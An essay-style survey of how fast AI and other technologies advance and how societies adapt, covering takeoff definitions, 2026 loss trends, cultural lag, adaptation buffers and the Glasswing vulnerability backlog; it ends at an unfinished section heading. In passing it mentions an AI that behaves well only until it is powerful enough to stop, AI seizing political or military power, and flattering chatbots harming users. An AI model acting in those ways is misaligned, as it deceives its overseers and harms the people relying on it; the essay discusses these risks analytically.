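# The speed of technological change: how it affects public attitudes and preparation, and the case for slowing it

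## What it means for a technology to arrive fast or slowly

The speed of technological change is the rate at which new techniques appear, improve, spread and alter the way people live. Economists, historians and political scientists have asked whether a society copes better with a change when it takes fifty years rather than five. Gradualism is the view that a given change does less harm when it takes more time.

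Most recent writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters define it numerically, as AI that would multiply the growth rate of the world economy by ten if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. In 2026 senior scientists at the leading AI companies publicly discussed pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping their progress. "Fast" can mean at least five different things, so anyone who wants slower change has to specify which speed they want to lower.

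### Five meanings of "fast"

Saying that a technology will arrive fast often just means that it will arrive soon. A timeline is the expected date at which a given level of AI arrives, so a forecaster who names 2029 has a shorter timeline than one who names 2060. The date alone doesn't indicate what the years before and after it will be like.

People also use the word for takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. They measure from the point when AI is near human level, so their definition leaves out all earlier progress.

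Others use the terms for the shape of the path, meaning whether progress jumps suddenly or rises smoothly. In September 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated this on a chat server. The introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* labels their positions "soft" and "hard" takeoff. In a soft takeoff, investment and capability rise continuously, and the world already looks strange by the time human-level AI exists. In a hard takeoff, AI development undergoes something like a phase change. A smooth rise can still be fast. A capability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without ever jumping.

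Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to general use. On some accounts, this takes decades no matter how quickly laboratories develop new capabilities. The forecasting slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* likewise distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast its impact on the world grows.

Finally, change can be fast relative to adaptation, meaning the changes in law, skills, habits and defences that reduce the harm from a given level of a technology. A ten-year rollout is slow for a firm that retrains its staff every year but fast for a legal system that needs fifteen years to settle a new question of liability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, uses this meaning when it warns that AI may force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them.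 If AI also helped people legislate or patch software faster, the same rate of technical progress would be slower in this sense.

### When a takeoff counts as slow

The best-known classes of takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

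In 2018, Christiano proposed measuring the speed of takeoff by economic growth instead of elapsed time. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.) Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff by this test would be the fastest economic change on record. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a cruder version of a technology is usually easier to build and has nearly as large an effect. AI good enough to produce 50% annual growth should therefore come before AI good enough to produce 100%, probably by years.

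History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked estimates of world output going back to long before agriculture, looking for any doubling that was not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled within 4,000 years before, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for those millennia are sparse, so the exceptions are weak evidence in either direction.

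It is less obvious whether gradual technical progress would pass Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it adds little to total output until shortly before it dominates, so a takeoff that is slow in the laboratory can be fast in economic terms. One reply to that post includes a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output, at 1 unit each, to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced 1/81 of a unit. If human output grew by 3% a year over those four years, total output rose about 2.2-fold, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

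The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Total output rises by about a quarter in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows along a smooth exponential curve in both cases. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is near a tripling of AI output each year.

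### The objection to output as a measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI Impacts study, thinks anyone trying to prevent a disaster should watch for the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than watch output. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI capabilities, but possibly of different capabilities and after different delays. Accelerating the whole economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing incumbents. Seizing political or military power may take less time, and a single system too expensive for ordinary work might be enough. Rival states could also hoard their best AI, shifting the balance of power without growth speeding up. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5% a year until the moment everyone dies.

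Kokotajlo cited as a precedent that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. A critic replied that signs of acceleration were already visible in the leading countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his argument less than he had thought.

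The logical point still holds despite that concession, because the two delays need not match. It matters less to someone worried about wages and jobs, who can learn a lot from output, than to someone worried about losing control of AI, who may get the signal too late. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether there are many different AI systems and developers, whether people are alarmed, and how strange the world has already become. These conditions are closer to what people care about than output is, but much harder to measure.

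A middle course is to count the tasks AI can do. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Assuming human-level AI by 2100, the paper gives a 50% chance that this transition takes less than three years and a 25% chance that it takes less than one. When only tasks in AI research are counted, the same forecast gives a 30% chance of a transition in under three years. Research should be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so much of the acceleration has already happened by the time the wider count begins.

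### Two paths to the same date

A slow takeoff is different from a late arrival, as a hypothetical example using the same measure shows. On both paths below, AI can do 10% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2040.

| Start of year | Steady path | Late surge |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2035 | 55% | 10% |
| 2039 | 91% | 10% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% |

The steady path gains nine percentage points a year. It passes 20% early in 2031, and its takeoff lasts almost nine years. The late surge passes 20% about six weeks into 2039 and finishes in under eleven months. AI that can do everything arrives on the same day on both paths, but the steady path's takeoff is about ten times as long. Moving either path twenty years later would delay arrival without changing the length of the takeoff. Early or late arrival can therefore occur with a slow or fast takeoff,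 and some people favour early arrival with a slow takeoff as a policy aim.

On the steady path, AI can also do more at every date between the start and the end. It can do half of all tasks by 2034, five years sooner than in the surge. Christiano observed that slow takeoff in general brings more change sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist. Gradual change is therefore incompatible with a decade in which nothing happens, unless the end date is also later.

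The table also separates actual speed from expected speed, since each affects people even when the two differ. Someone who lived through the late surge and judged by experience would reach 2039 expecting little change, and would be unprepared for all the change that followed. People may also act on a forecast of fast change that turns out to be wrong by decades, or on a forecast of technology that never arrives. A student who believes that AI will do all accountancy within five years may choose another profession, and a government may rush through a law.

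### The pace in late 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how fast the company's models have improved by recording their pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had held back from training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means the models gave the correct token a typical probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

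Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

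That does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) made this point on behalf of the rival developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported his comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The slow stretch before 2026 is misleading for the same reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training made the models far more useful. Epoch AI's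 *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four capability measures during that flat period, around the arrival of models that reason step by step.

Other measures give different multiples. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Loss may also understate some advances. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss can't fall below some unknown floor, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results, so a modest drop in loss accompanied a sudden jump in mathematical ability.

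Whether the break will last depends partly on its cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed research and scaling produced results at the same time, around March 2026. If so, part of the steep slope is catching up, and extending it in a straight line would overstate the future pace.

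A base model's loss is an even less direct measure of social change. It is settled before anyone outside the company has used the model, and it contains no information about how many hospitals or schools will adopt the finished product or how quickly courts and workers will adjust. Even inside AI companies, practice can lag behind forecasts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the systems complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the best-known forecasts had projected.

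## How societies adapt to a new technology, and why speed strains them

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a society change at different rates. New machines and materials usually come first, and the laws, customs and institutions people need to live with them come later. He called this delay cultural lag.

Ogburn's most detailed example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. Accidents were rare on farms and in craft workshops, and an injured worker could sue a negligent master under the common law. Machine industry made accidents common, but courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if the worker had also been careless, or if a fellow employee was to blame. In 44% of the 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, the victim received no compensation, not even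 medical expenses.

The remedy was a law that made employers pay injured workers almost automatically, without a lawsuit. Germany had one by 1884. No American state had one in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states did by the start of 1922. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century. If death rates from 1870 to 1910 were the same as in the 1910s, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents during that period.

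Americans could have copied the German scheme for the last 25 years of the delay, and once a few states had acted, most of the others followed within a decade. Getting started was hard because workers needed the change, but legislatures that represented everyone had to make it, and most of them met only every two years. Ogburn expected lags like this to pile up as inventions came faster, perhaps until a revolution cleared many of them at once. If a society takes 50 years to adjust to each major change, it will be adjusting to two at a time when a new one comes every 25 years, and to ten when one comes every five years.

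The sociologist C. Wright Mills later objected that the idea of cultural lag is a judgement about what ought to change, disguised as a statement about timing. Ogburn did have to judge when compensation laws became necessary, and he conceded that such dates are hard to fix. Choosing a different date would change the length of the lag, but on any plausible dating, injured workers went without compensation for decades.

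### Why acting early is difficult

The historian of science David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), described a dilemma for anyone who wants to avoid such delays. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have redesigned cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution that mass motoring would cause.

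*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, observes that few people foresaw AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users' mental health. Many people did predict that AI would soon manipulate elections, but that had not happened when they wrote the guide.

Speed makes the dilemma worse because more people come to rely on a technology before its harms appear. Suppose a harm takes five years of use to show. If the number of users doubles every five years, twice as many people use the technology by then. If it doubles every year, 32 times as many do. (Economists have built formal models of this kind of learning.)

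Societies have controlled new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, may still emit pollutants that regulators know how to measure and limit. Regulators typically started late, as with cars, when millions of dirty ones were already on the road, but then caught up. Civil aviation and nuclear power are more complicated, but a small number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection.

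The article adds that catching up succeeds only if the damage is reversible. Limiting exhaust fumes cleans the air even when the limit comes late, but a fish stock that has collapsed may not recover once fishing is restricted. The article also finds risks harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, or when the danger depends on how people respond to it. Both are true of general-purpose AI, so the record on car exhausts is only weak grounds for confidence about managing it. Collingridge's remedy was to worry less about prediction and prefer decisions that people can reverse or correct later.

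### Asymmetric acceleration

Faster technological change is dangerous when other processes don't speed up with it. Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that if every process in history ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen sooner. They call it asymmetric acceleration when only some processes speed up. Speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't keep pace with it, including human thought, negotiation and learning.

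One thought experiment compresses the changes of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

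The 31-hour crisis is slightly misleading, because ten times as much invention wouldn't make a naval blockade happen ten times as fast. A second thought experiment avoids this problem by keeping technology at its historical pace and cutting the time people have to deal with it. In it, everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Parliaments, laboratories and families would face the same century of inventions with a tenth of the time to think about them.

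Some institutions also have fixed schedules, which faster research does not shorten. In 2020 a key American meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the drug regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that faster progress would bring distinctive problems, and say explicitly that they are not arguing it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. This narrower claim is easier to defend, partly because slow processes can also obstruct people who want to do harm. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that anyone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn practical skills. Better answers from a chatbot speed up only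 part of that work, and governments can make the other steps even harder.

### How adaptation works

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares adapting to AI with building sea walls as the climate warms. Sea walls reduce the damage from whatever warming occurs, while cutting carbon emissions tackles the cause.

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are personalised messages designed to trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. Society can respond in three ways:

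- **Avoid:** make the attack harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding the contact details of staff or making punishment more likely.
- **Defend:** stop the emails from working, by training staff to recognise them and requiring a second employee's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- **Remedy:** limit the damage after a theft. An arms manufacturer might keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer can't trust what the thief is selling.

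To choose among such measures, a society has to identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, put some into effect, measure the results and repeat the process. This can take a long time even when the facts are clear. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Fast change can make a response obsolete before it takes effect. Suppose a regulator needs two years to go from assessing a risk to enforcing a rule. If the dangerous capability doubles every two years, it will be twice as great when the rule is enforced as when the regulator assessed it. If it doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as great. Bernardi and colleagues also worry that some harms become harder to repair if nobody acts in time. Sudden mass unemployment, for example, could cause political instability, which would be harder to address than the early stages of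 automation.

It is hard to predict how well a country would cope. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose tracking indicators such as stockpiles of medicines, the supply of cybersecurity professionals and how quickly organisations install software fixes. When they tried the method on Australia, they found some weaknesses but had no agreed standard for how much preparation is enough.

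### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for all this an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming, and ends when that capability is widely available. During the buffer, a government might help power companies strengthen their computer systems, or tighten checks on who can order synthetic DNA.

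Buffers end because a given level of AI keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, even as the best models get more expensive to build. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but because soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land. Toner therefore thinks that permanently restricting access to dangerous AI would be oppressive and ineffective, and that delaying access for a while is more realistic.

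The length of the buffer depends largely on how fast costs fall. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth as much. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to create would be affordable to a group with $1 million after four years, or after two if costs fell tenfold every year. A leak can end the buffer almost immediately. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

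Better testing and forecasting would lengthen a buffer by giving earlier warning, and developers can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of new capabilities, which is one aim of proposals to slow AI. Toner admits that neither may be enough if progress is very fast. Several new dangers could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil, and the same officials would have to divide their attention among them. A new technique could also make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

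### A buffer in practice: software flaws in 2026

Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and other organisations, so that they would have time to repair critical software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named the effort Project Glasswing.

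Finding software flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of these projects depend on a few maintainers who check reports and write repairs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by May, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

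Anthropic publishes a ledger of the security flaws it finds in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked it. The September figures below come from his article *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

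| | September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| – reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| – withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 2,073 |
| – not yet reported | 191 | 193 |

In about two months, the total grew by nearly 12,000 and the number marked fixed grew by 15. At that pace, maintainers would need more than fifty years to clear the 4,866 reports awaiting a fix.

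Many more flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. In September, it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than the ledger's total for all projects after seven months.

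Some of the backlog isn't dangerous either. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he had received, and 19 of those 34 weren't vulnerabilities. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Attackers also seem to have made little use of these discoveries so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and reports only two known to have been exploited.

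Even so, people couldn't check reports as fast as the machine produced them. The average serious bug was patched reasonably quickly, in about two weeks, but there were too many reports to review. Anthropic had the same problem before the reports even reached maintainers. In October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. If reports keep arriving faster than people can deal with them, the backlog will keep growing even with a longer buffer. Maintainers need more help or better reports to benefit from the extra time.

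They may have little extra time. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best models. If so, by November other developers' models were probably approaching what Mythos could do in April.

### Can AI speed up adaptation too?

If asymmetric acceleration is the problem, one solution is to speed up what lags. AI is already doing this for some companies. Anthropic reported in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. According to Techzine, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, nearly ten times as many as the open-source ledger recorded in seven months, although the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix.

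Automated testing tools offer a precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems. On the early internet, however, worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds were able to knock major shopping sites offline before defences improved.

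AI speeds up only some of the steps. If people's checking takes up half of the time needed to deal with a flaw, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other steps took no time, it would be only twice as fast. AI can help with the checking too, but curl's experience suggests that people still need to read AI's reports sceptically. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same limit in politics, where AI advisers could help a great deal but people would still have to understand the advice and institutions would still have their schedules.

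Faster defence is therefore most plausible for an organisation that controls its own code and employs specialists. A volunteer who maintains a software library in the evenings gets more reports of flaws but has no extra time to deal with them. Hospitals, schools and small government agencies are in a similar position, and Kapoor and Narayanan regard them as especially exposed.

### Is diffusion slow anyway?

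Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a method, such as the language model, from its development into products, its early adoption and the later changes people make to adapt to it. Companies have to build something useful, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability affects the economy much. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that buying more chips doesn't speed up that process.

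If they are right, society will have more time to adapt than the pace of laboratory progress suggests. The review adds that, on this view, laws against the catastrophic dangers of future AI would be premature, because legislators would regulate the wrong things. This argument uses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to wait.

A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from those brought by earlier inventions. That is a fair point about how far AI might eventually change society, though it doesn't show that the change will be fast.

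The economic evidence in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay supports the view that AI is spreading slowly. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. But these figures measure AI's effects, not how many people or firms have adopted it. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. And the figures would look much the same shortly before a sudden surge.

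Glasswing gives more direct evidence of adoption in one field, where it was rapid. Within a month, several partner organisations were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before, and Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs. This shows that adoption doesn't have a single natural speed, but these were well-funded technology companies with an urgent reason to act, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an insurer or a town council will adopt AI.

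Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can move quickly too. A criminal doesn't need to retrain a workforce or get a new process past a compliance department. An accountant might therefore have years to adjust to a new model, while a hospital has only months to secure its computers against attackers who use it. For that reason, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and they accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

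## Does gradual change alert people or lull them?

A longer buffer helps only if people notice the danger and start preparing. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would make them notice. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a slow takeoff, the dangers of AI become visible while there is still time to act.
2. Because people can see the dangers, concern spreads well beyond specialists.
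3. Because the problem looks imminent, concern turns into support for safety work, at least as strong as support for work on climate change.
4. That support increases the total amount of safety work, perhaps hundreds of times over.

They also expected each piece of work to be worth several times more, because researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those would look like. They concluded that anyone with influence should generally push for a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers should concentrate on fast ones. If 100 people would work on safety in a fast takeoff and 20,000 in a slow one, an extra researcher would add 1% to the effort in the fast takeoff and 0.005% in the slow one.

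The dangers become visible early only if weaker AI goes wrong in roughly the same ways as stronger AI. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, expects that in a slow takeoff it will, so alignment problems (failures to make AI pursue what its developers intend) would appear in ordinary products and companies would pay people to fix them. But companies have most reason to fix the faults that customers notice, such as flattery, which may lose them business. They have less reason to fix an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop, because it loses them no business before then.

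Safety work also takes time to grow. If the number of researchers doubled every year, it would grow 128-fold in seven years but only eightfold in three. An increase of "hundreds of times" is therefore much more plausible in a takeoff that lasts decades than in one that lasts a few years, unless AI does much of the research itself.

### How harmless steps can discredit warnings

The argument that gradual change alerts people is weakest where it assumes that seeing AI advance will make them worry about it. People may instead get used to each new system and conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, and they would have some reason to. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the warnings are right, and that if they are, each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. After ten harmless generations, they should lower the 50% to about 26%.

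The calculation assumes that the danger is the same in every generation. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability no system has reached, ten harmless generations are no evidence, and your estimate should still be 50%. People who watch a gradual takeoff can't easily tell which situation they are in. They will also depend on AI more each year, so they will have more to lose by believing the warnings.

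A sharp threshold may get more scrutiny than gradual change. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, scientists checked whether it could destroy the Earth. In both cases, there was an obvious deadline for answering the question. A developer that improves its AI a little every month has no such deadline. If each of 50 small steps carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 40%, which hardly anyone would accept in a single leap.

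These precedents are weaker than they look, because both inquiries concluded that it was safe to go ahead, and nobody knows whether the projects would have stopped if the findings had been less reassuring. A fast takeoff also might not have a recognisable threshold. And people can get used to a technology without neglecting its dangers. Nuclear power stations became a normal part of the electricity supply, but almost everyone still expects them to have elaborate safety systems.

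### What people notice about a warming climate

Climate change offers some evidence on whether people notice gradual change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how long unusual temperatures remain worth mentioning. They used a list of keywords to find posts about the weather among 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. They then tested whether people commented less on an unusual temperature if their county had experienced similar ones over the previous 15 years.

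People commented more when cold weather was colder than usual, or when hot, humid weather was hotter than usual. But if a county had been 3°C colder than its old average for more than five years in a row, people no longer commented more on the cold. The extra comments on heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people base their idea of normal weather on what they experienced two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

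People might have stopped commenting because they had bought warmer coats or air conditioners and the temperature no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years. People had stopped talking about weather that still made them unhappy. This is often called the boiling frog effect, after the false story that a frog won't jump out of water that heats slowly.

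The speed of change matters a great deal when people's baseline for "normal" moves. If they compare today's weather with that of about five years ago, they notice only the last five years of warming. Warming of 3°C spread evenly over a century would always feel like 0.15°C, while the same warming over 20 years would feel like 0.75°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline to a climate model with high emissions, they found that an average of 26% of years would seem cooler than expected, despite severe warming by 2100.

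The study measures what people mention, not what they worry about or vote for. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that people's beliefs about climate change depend on many other things, including their politics. Moore and colleagues also compared belief in climate change across counties and found it was related to how temperatures compared with recent years, even after allowing for longer-term warming. They treat this result as preliminary. They studied only average temperatures, and suspect that people get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily.

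How people see a trend also depends on how it is measured. For *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake data rated it at 7.5.

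In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 398 people whether the data contained a sudden shift. It didn't, but 73% of those who saw the lake data said it did, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who reported a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model designed to find sudden shifts produced a similar error. Temperatures vary a lot from year to year, so the model could treat a slow rise as part of that variation. With yes-or-no data, a run of winters without ice looked more like a sudden shift.

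The effect also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71. This may be partly because people care more about losing their skating than about a temperature reading. When Liu and colleagues labelled the same yes-or-no graph with temperatures instead of ice, the less emotive labels made a difference only when the trend was unclear. In the journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), they stress that their approach doesn't mean selecting data to exaggerate a trend.

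Both studies suggest that people could underrate a slow takeoff if they followed it mainly through small improvements in test scores. They might pay more attention when AI does something for the first time, such as solving a famous mathematical problem, even if the underlying progress is smooth. But participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments looked at a graph for a couple of minutes and then gave a rating. They didn't live through 80 winters or have to act on the result. Temperature is also an imperfect comparison for AI, because a hotter summer is more of the same, while better AI can do new kinds of things.

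### Focusing events

Political scientists have long argued that governments act on a problem when something draws attention to it. In *After Disaster* (1997) and related work, Thomas Birkland describes "focusing events" that do this. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for well over a decade, and passed a major law in 1990.

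A disaster doesn't guarantee a response. Birkland found that earthquakes in the United States led to more discussion of preventive policy than hurricanes did, partly because a community of scientists and engineers was ready with proposals after each earthquake. No comparable group had proposals ready after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Liu and colleagues write that they had long hoped a terrible hurricane or heatwave would finally make governments act decisively on the climate, but that this still hasn't happened.

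If Birkland is right, gradual change and sudden events can work together. A slow takeoff would give specialists time to organise, study the problem and draft laws. It would also leave more time for accidents serious enough to alarm people but too small to be catastrophic. In a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, the first focusing event might be the catastrophe itself, and officials would have no draft laws ready to pass. The smaller accidents would help only if they happened early enough and people interpreted them correctly.

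### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

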